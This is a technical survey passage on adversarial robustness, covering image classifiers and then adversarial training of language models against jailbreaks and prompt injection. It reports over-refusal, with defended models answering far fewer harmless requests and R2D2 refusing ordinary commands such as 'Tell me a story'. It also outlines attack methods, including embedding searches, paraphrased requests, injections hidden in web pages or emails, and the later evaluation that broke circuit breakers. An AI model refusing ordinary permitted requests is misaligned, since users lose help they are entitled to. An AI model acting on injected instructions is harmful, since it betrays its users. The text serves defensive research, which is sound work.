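Schmidt and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that robust classification needs more examples. They study two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, in d dimensions. Each input equals yμ plus random noise, where μ is an unknown list of d numbers, each of size about 1. The noise in each number may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). One example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% error. To get the same error under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε, the learner needs a number of examples proportional to ε²√d, and no algorithm can manage with many fewer.

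The formula for the worst-case margin of a linear classifier explains why. Suppose d is 10,000, the noise level is 6, ε is 0.25, and the weight vector w is the single example multiplied by its label. On a new input, the margin averages about 10,000 with a spread of about 3,650, so the error is roughly 0.3%. However, w consists mostly of noise, which largely cancels on clean inputs but which an attacker can exploit in every coordinate. The absolute values of w add up to about 48,500, and the attacker can reduce the margin by 0.25 times this sum, or about 12,100, which is more than the average margin. Averaging five examples reduces the noise in w, so the attacker can remove only about 5,700 and the robust error drops below 1%.

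The size of the effect depends on the data, as the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also notes. If every input value is +1 or −1, a classifier that first applies a threshold can learn to be robust from a single example. This probably helps explain why MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, is much easier than CIFAR-10, and why the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned a threshold in its first layer. The theorem gives no estimate of how many photographs would be needed for robustness on CIFAR-10.

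### Unlabelled and generated images

Extra images do not need human labels. Ordinary classification takes fewer examples than robust classification, so an ordinary network can label new photographs well enough for adversarial training to use them. Yair Carmon and colleagues did this in 2019 with 500,000 photographs, and RobustBench lists their network at 59.53% robust accuracy.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used no outside photographs for CIFAR-10. They trained with images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in small steps and had itself learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. With 50 million generated images they reached 70.69%, and they report that robust overfitting disappeared. These are results under AutoAttack at 8/255:

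| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| PGD with early stopping | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | None | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| TRADES-type loss (Carmon and colleagues) | 500,000 photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| TRADES (Wang and colleagues) | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| TRADES, current leader | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

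The networks differ in size, but Wang and colleagues also list results that allow closer comparisons. Their largest architecture, with 70 layers, had scored 57.14% in earlier work without extra images, so the generated images and longer training together added 13.6 points. Moving from a 28-layer network to the 70-layer one, with 50 million images in both cases, added 3.5 points.

It is surprising that generated images help so much, because the generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier. Apart from what its designers built in, its images contain no new information about the world. The original training set must therefore have held enough information for at least 70% robust accuracy, but adversarial training on that set alone failed to extract it. A shortage of information of the kind Schmidt and colleagues describe cannot explain the difference between 57% and 71%.

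Training length also matters. On the 28-layer network, training on 20 million generated images for 2,400 epochs gave 67.31%, while training on 50 million for 1,600 epochs gave 67.17%. Diffusion models can also help in another way. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its internal features with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

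Progress on the public leaderboards has since slowed. All 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from RobustBench date from 2024 or earlier, and 73.71% was still the highest reliable score in 2026. Wang and colleagues' network still leads on CIFAR-100, at 42.66%. On ImageNet at 4/255, the strongest networks include large versions of the Swin transformer and of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design. These two were still among the four main robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (November 2026). Both were trained against three-step PGD, as was the Swin transformer that scored 56.12% in the gradient-penalty comparison.

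### A scaling law for robust accuracy

The current CIFAR-10 leader came out of an attempt to measure how far more images and larger networks could go. For *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted several formulas to the test loss, which was the TRADES loss. For generated images as good as real ones, the main formula is:

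L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The last term is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and images, and it is higher when the generated images are worse. Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes 18 times as many weights, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Each reduction of 0.01 in the loss adds about 0.75 points of accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack.

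The law suggested that earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the number of images. With the same computation as the 70.69% network, one with less than a third as many weights scored 71.59%. The leader has 366 million weights and saw 500 million generated images, counting repeats. For these numbers and the best generator in the study, the law predicts an accuracy of 73.6%, and divides the shortfall as follows:

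| Change | Loss removed | Accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited network size | 0.059 | 4.4 points |
| Unlimited images from the same generator | 0.075 | 5.6 points |
| Generated images as good as real ones | 0.081 | 6.1 points |
| None of these (loss that remains) | – | 10.2 points missing |

The predicted ceiling is thus about 90%, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best run used.

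The ceiling is much less certain than the other terms because it comes from extrapolating far beyond the data. A second formula in the same paper puts the remaining loss at 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. A third has no remaining loss and fits a plain power law to the lowest loss reached at each level of computation. It predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, whereas under the main formula the loss can never fall below 0.56 with images of that quality. The existing runs are not enough to tell which formula is right.

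The image term is also ambiguous because the network saw nearly every image just once in these runs, so D measures both the number of distinct images and the amount of training. Some of the 5.6 points may be due to too few weight updates.

### People and the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions of these images. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the correct label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this test, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, and some pictures had acquired visible features of a bird, a deer or a dog.

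If people classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The match may well be a coincidence. The 90.46% figure does not measure human robustness, because the attack targeted the network rather than people. The raters were only three colleagues, and they also misclassified more than a tenth of the clean versions of these images, which no attack can explain. The stronger finding is that the usual budget of 8/255 can change what people see in some 32 × 32 images, at least when the attack targets a robust network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

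### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

PGD training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network by about eight points. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, and separately Hongyang Zhang and colleagues, who introduced TRADES, argued that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In the problems they constructed, such as the one with alternating labels, an allowed change to the input can alter the best possible answer, so no amount of data can prevent the loss.

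Raghunathan and colleagues replied that a small change to a photograph does not normally change its correct label, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust should exist. They then showed that robust training can lower clean accuracy even when such a classifier exists. In their example, most inputs are whole numbers, and the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number. Ordinary training on a few examples fits a straight line, which is right at every whole number. Robust training also requires the output to stay constant close to each example, so it has to fit a staircase, and with 40 examples it gets many of the steps wrong. With 25,000 examples, it does slightly better than ordinary training. The problem is convex, so the optimiser does not cause the loss of accuracy, and adding unlabelled examples removes most of that loss.

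CIFAR-10 has largely followed the same pattern. The loss of clean accuracy shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues used more of the training set, and the current leader's clean accuracy of 93.68% is only about a point below the 94.78% of the ordinary network on RobustBench. This comparison somewhat understates the loss, because the ordinary network was trained without generated images and the best ordinary classifiers are now close to 100%. Those classifiers use different architectures, however, so *VanillaBench* warns against attributing the whole difference to robustness. The invalid images also give the original argument some support, because an allowed change does seem to alter the right answer for about 7% of the test set.

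With very few examples, adversarial training can lower robust accuracy too. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang proved this in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy* (2023) for a linear classifier trained on fewer examples than each input has values. One input value determines the class, the others are noise, and the attacker may change only the informative one. If the classes are 12 apart on that value and the attacker can move each example by 4.5, the classes are only 3 apart in the attacked training examples. The classifier then gives the informative value a quarter of the weight, relative to the noise, that it would have after standard training. It can use the noise to memorise a small training set, so its clean error rises by more than its sensitivity to the attack falls, and robust accuracy drops.

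Clarysse and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks that told water birds from land birds while an attacker changed the lighting on the bird. Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training with few examples and better with many. All their attacks visibly hide part of what identifies the object, so the finding isn't evidence that adversarial training is harmful against faint ℓ∞ changes, where it helps greatly on CIFAR-10.

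### Dividing the shortfall

The ResNet-18 from the weight-perturbation study gives the clearest split between training error and generalisation gap for a network trained without extra images. After 200 epochs of PGD training, its robust accuracy was 84% on training images and 43% on test images. Its 57% test error therefore consists of 16 points of training error and a generalisation gap of 41 points. The 16 points are probably due to the network's size, since wider networks reached 100% on training images. Some of the 57 points must also come from attacked images that no longer match their labels, but nobody has counted these for this network.

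Bartoldson and colleagues divided the leading network's 26.3-point shortfall into 7.3 points from invalid images and 19.0 from images that people can still recognise. Memorisation probably accounts for much less of this shortfall than it did in 2020. One of their networks trained only on generated images, saw each one once, and still reached 71.7%. A network cannot reach a low loss by memorising when every image is new to it, so this one falls short because it is too small, has had too little training or a poor optimiser, or has learned from images that differ from real ones. The objection that training loss is already near zero no longer applies to such a network, so better optimisation could matter again.

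Attacking a few thousand fresh images from the generator would show how much of the 19 points comes from the difference between generated and real images. If the network is much more robust on the fresh images than on the test set, that difference is the cause. Similar vulnerability on both would mean that the network has not learned the task well enough. To separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, one could train two copies of the network for the same number of updates, one on 300 million distinct images and the other on 30 million repeated ten times. Equal scores would mean that the "data" term in the scaling law reflects optimisation. Estimating the share of invalid images requires a larger group of raters from outside the research team, who should see the clean and attacked versions of a random sample of the whole test set, including images the network classified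 correctly.

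## Whether these methods carry over to language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its reply one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people can often get an answer by rewording the request or adding text to it. These altered prompts are called jailbreaks. They resemble adversarial images, and researchers have tried to train models to resist them in the same way.

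Text is different, however, because tokens are discrete and an attacker cannot alter one slightly. There is also no equivalent of the 8/255 budget, since a jailbreak may rewrite or translate the whole request. The harm is an unwanted answer rather than a wrong label. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a classifier should keep its answer when the input changes a little, whereas a chat model should avoid harmful content whatever the prompt.

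### The objective for refusals

Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe reply y (usually a refusal) and a harmful reply ŷ. *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, introduced a training method called R2D2 whose loss most later work has adapted:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y, ŷ) of [ −log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) ] + the average over (u, v) of [ −log p(v | u) ]

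Here δ is the allowed change to the prompt that makes the harmful reply most probable. The first term makes the safe reply more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The last term preserves helpfulness by training on ordinary requests u with good replies v.

Without this last term, which covers ordinary requests, a model could do perfectly by refusing everything, because refusal is the right response to every harmful request. Some small image classifiers collapsed in a similar way, giving every image the same label.

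The second term has no minimum. Lowering the harmful reply's probability from 10^−10 to 10^−20 reduces the loss by 23, although both probabilities are negligible. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore almost flattens the first two terms beyond a cut-off. The attack also targets one particular harmful reply, so training may miss changes that produce a different one. Engstrom and colleagues raised the same objection to the targeted attacks in adversarial logit pairing.

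With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. The budget around an image allows far more changes, but PGD still works there because each small step along the gradient leads to another valid image. A small step away from a token leads to a point that matches no token, so a text search has to try whole replacements and run the model on each. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for R2D2 to attack one prompt, compared with 10 of each for a ten-step continuous search.

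### Searching among embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Xhonneux and colleagues search in this continuous space. Their method, CAT, works as follows:

1. Look up the embeddings of a harmful request.
2. Take ten gradient steps that raise the probability of the harmful reply, keeping the change to each embedding within a length of ε.
3. Compute the first two terms of the loss at the changed embeddings, and the helpfulness term on ordinary conversations.
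4. Update the weights.

With ε set at 0.05 to 0.1 times the average size of an embedding, a change probably never reaches the embedding of another token, so the changes allowed in training include none of the attacks a user could type. For images, the loss found by a search is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Here it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the loss from text attacks, so the defence works only if robustness to embedding changes transfers to text.

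Robustness gained by training against embedding attacks carries over to text attacks to a considerable extent. CAT raised average robustness to text attacks on all the models tested, which had 2 to 7 billion weights. An attack in which another language model rewrites the request succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr-7B trained with CAT, compared with 40% against R2D2. In a related experiment, fine-tuning without the embedding attack gave no improvement. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a text search, but the p-value of 0.0075 suggests that they compared only four models.

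Their second method, CAPO, uses the loss (h − 1/(2β))², where

h = log( p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x) ) − log( p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) )

and p₀ is the model before training. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2. The odds of the safe reply over the harmful one should then be e², or about 7.4, times as high under attack as they originally were without one. Because the target is finite, training does not keep pushing towards refusal, and CAPO needs no separate data to preserve helpfulness.

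CAPO also worked with a one-step attack, which gave similar robustness but a slightly worse trade-off with helpfulness. This does not show that language models are immune to catastrophic overfitting, because CAPO made only 360 updates, while the collapses on CIFAR-10 usually came after thousands.

Theorists have begun to explain the transfer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses embedding attacks in a simplified attention model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a related result that training against added text of a given length protects against added text that is quadratically longer. If the constants were favourable, training against 20 added tokens might protect against several hundred.

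Continuous and text attacks also seem to exploit different weaknesses. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that 80 artificial embeddings optimised to break one model did not work on others with embeddings of the same size. Text jailbreaks, however, often transfer between models. Continuous attacks may therefore exploit peculiarities of one network, while text attacks exploit something that models share.

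### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack further into the network, to the activations that the layers pass on to one another. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, expected this to work better because later activations represent more abstract features. If f is the part of the network before the attack and g the part after it, the harmful-request loss becomes:

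−log p(y | g(f(x) + δ)) + log p(ŷ | g(f(x) + δ))

The attacker minimises the same loss with the two replies swapped, which makes the harmful reply more likely and the safe one less likely. In models with about 30 layers, the attacks targeted layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the length of the change at each layer. To preserve helpfulness, training either included ordinary conversations or penalised the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions on those conversations. The penalty generally worked better.

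On Llama 3 8B, they combined attacks on the embeddings and the activations. These are the success rates of two text attacks:

| Training | Search for added text | Rewritten requests | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7% | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training without attacks | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| With embedding and latent attacks | 0.9% | 3.3% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone provided most of the protection against added text but none against rewriting, for which the continuous attacks made the difference.

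Sheshadri and colleagues used about 700 times fewer forward and backward passes than R2D2 on Llama 2, but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The difference is probably because the many forward passes in R2D2's text search run efficiently in parallel.

### Training on text and mixing the two

Training on real text avoids the question of transfer from embeddings, but the model may learn only the type of text it sees. *MixAT* (2025) compares the approaches and proposes a combination. Its allowed set is

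{ x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

so the embedding search starts from a paraphrased harmful request. By default, half of the batches use paraphrases and half use the original requests. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one of seven tests succeeds, and the next column is the share of 250 harmless requests in a test called XSTest that the model answers:

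| Training | Added text | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless requests answered | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 (added text) | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| CAT (embeddings) | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| LAT with KL penalty | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
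| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some added text | 2.5% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

R2D2 and training on paraphrases each protect well against the attack they train on but poorly against the other. One-step training on images had the same weakness. Combining attacks helps, but they have to be generated during training, against the model as it changes. In MixAT, generating all the attacks in advance on the original model raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

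The weak LAT result may be partly due to tuning. The released LAT version of Llama 3 8B failed on 40% of requests, while a version retrained for the MixAT paper with the public code failed on 67.5%.

Adversarial training made most of these models much less helpful. On the largest one, Qwen2.5-32B, MixAT cut the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 100% to 7.5%, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 98.8% to 47.2%. The model's MMLU score hardly changed, from 81.1% to 80.7%.

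The knowledge score is misleading here. Xhonneux and colleagues note that researchers usually run knowledge tests without the chat format (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply), and that a model may refuse far more often when the format is present. They found that R2D2 had partly learned to refuse requests because of their phrasing. It refused "Tell me a story", a command like the harmful requests in its training, but answered when they made the same request as a polite question.

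### Changing representations without a search

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, dispense with the inner problem. There may be countless prompts that lead to a harmful reply, but they reasoned that the model has to pass through similar internal states to write it. Their method disrupts those states, whichever prompt caused them. Let r₀ and r be the activations of the original and the new model, s a text with harmful content and u an ordinary one. At step t of T, the loss is:

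α(1 − t/2T) · max(0, cos(r₀(s), r(s))) + α(t/2T) · ‖r₀(u) − r(u)‖

The first term of the loss turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones. The second term preserves helpfulness by keeping the activations on ordinary text where they were. The second term's weight rises from zero until it equals the first's.

The average attack success rate across ten tests on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. A score for conversation quality barely changed, from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10, but refusals of ordinary user requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. Adversarial training reduced helpfulness much more in the MixAT comparison, although the tests differ.

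Zou and colleagues' evaluation overstated the robustness of circuit breakers. Their attack on the embeddings, which had no limit on its size, succeeded only 9.6% of the time. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reached 100% after a few simple changes to the attack, and compared the original result to the over-optimistic evaluations of image defences. Such an attack requires access to the model's internals, so it matters most for models whose weights are public.

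Later representation losses train for consistency, so that a model responds to an altered prompt as it does to the original. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports lower attack success on open-weight reasoning models. But the benefits can be narrow. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) trained three models to respond consistently when the same text was split into different tokens, which protected all three against retokenization. Against an attack that changes the text, matching activations at the end of the prompt helped all three models, but matching them over the reply as well made two of them more vulnerable.

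### Requests unlike the training data

Adversarial training on images left a large gap between performance on training data and on test data, and Hu and colleagues think language models have the same problem. The inner search for the worst change near each training prompt cannot make up for kinds of prompt that are missing from the data. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to write varied prompts for each harmful behaviour, keeps the 16 most effective and runs CAT's embedding search on them. DAT limits the number of search steps but not the size of the embedding changes.

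They tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful behaviours. The "generated prompts" attack uses the same kind of prompt generator as DAT's training:

| Training | Added text | Random variations | Generated prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
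| MixAT with some added text | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding search | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Every earlier defence fails on at least 77% of behaviours. This includes the version of MixAT that failed on only 15% of requests for this model in its developers' own tests. The two tests use different requests and judges, but a new type of attack explains most of the change. The circuit-breaker model's high score on harmless requests is not a fair result, because its training data included XSTest.

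DAT outperforms CAT almost only on the attack that resembles DAT's own training data, and the two are about equal on the others. The experiment therefore shows that training on a new kind of prompt removes a large weakness, but leaves open whether DAT would resist the next kind any better than MixAT resisted this one. Training on 16 varied prompts per behaviour instead of 1 lowered the success rate of generated prompts from 54% to 22%. On Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded against DAT for 18% of behaviours.

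### Prompt injection and frontier models

The largest recent efforts train models on text attacks, mostly to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. Resisting prompt injection is more like image classification than refusing harmful requests is, because there is a correct answer that the attack should not change. The model should do what it would have done without the injection.

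Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, build their loss on this idea. If x is the clean input and x′ the input with an injection, they minimise

−log σ( β log( p(y | x′) / p₀(y | x) ) − β log( p(ŷ | x′) / p₀(ŷ | x) ) )

where σ is the logistic function, y follows the user and ŷ follows the injection. Earlier work had put x′ in the denominators too, which ties the new model to the original one's behaviour under attack, the behaviour that training is supposed to change. CAPO already used the clean prompt there, because training was unstable otherwise.

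Chen and colleagues tried searching in embedding space and found it ineffective. Instead they test 240 candidate injections per example against the current weights, using other language models to write and judge them. This took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors for Llama 3.1 8B. These are the results, where the adaptive search may make 800 attempts per task:

| Model | Training | Fixed injections | Adaptive search |
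|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed injections, earlier loss | 1.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SecPO with adversarial training | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Fixed injections, earlier loss | 2.9% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecPO, reusing the 8B model's injections | 1.8% | 13.3% |

Defences that perform almost equally on the fixed test differ enormously under a search, much as image defences did when one-step attacks were replaced by stronger ones. Training did not make the model less helpful. The original Llama model averaged 46.9% over six benchmarks and the trained model 47.5%, probably because the model learns to carry on with the user's task rather than refuse it. The injections also worked surprisingly well for a second model, given how much MixAT lost with attacks prepared in advance. Perhaps the injections exploit weaknesses that models share, since they are written in ordinary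 language.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning alongside a varied group of defending models. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting it and finishing their original task, which discourages needless refusals. Training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI has used text attacks from earlier versions of the attacker to train every main model since GPT-5.2.

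In new scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, the latest model in the study. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one especially difficult type of injection, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. These tests may overstate its robustness because it was trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the same attacker they use. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for a 2025 competition, but those people were attacking older models and could not adapt to this one. Wallace and colleagues say robustness is "far from solved". They also note that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks of safety refusals, so its results provide little evidence about the problem that CAT, LAT and MixAT address.

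### Results that do not compare

Language models have no test of defences as widely accepted as AutoAttack is for images, and published figures for the same defence vary greatly. Against the R2D2 model, the rewriting attack succeeded 7.5% of the time according to *MixAT*, 40% according to Xhonneux and colleagues and 59.9% according to Zou and colleagues. For CAT on Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues report 10%, while *MixAT* reports 42.5% for the released model. These two sources therefore disagree about which defence is better. With 40 requests, the sampling error is at most 8 points, too small to account for such differences.

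Measurements of over-refusal also vary between studies. The original Llama 3 8B answers 98.0% of XSTest's harmless requests in *MixAT* but 66.0% in the tests by Hu and colleagues, so only comparisons within one study are informative.

None of these methods provides a certificate, and researchers have little evidence on whether gradient masking makes the embedding searches look more reliable than they are. An exact test would help, and it is feasible on a small model if the attacker may replace only one token in a 20-token prompt, because a vocabulary of 32,000 then gives only about 640,000 prompts to check. Running an embedding search and a text search on the same problem would show how far each result is from the true worst case, as exact solvers did for PGD on small image networks. Repeating the test on models trained with each kind of search would show how much robustness to embedding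 changes transfers to text, at least for single-token replacements.
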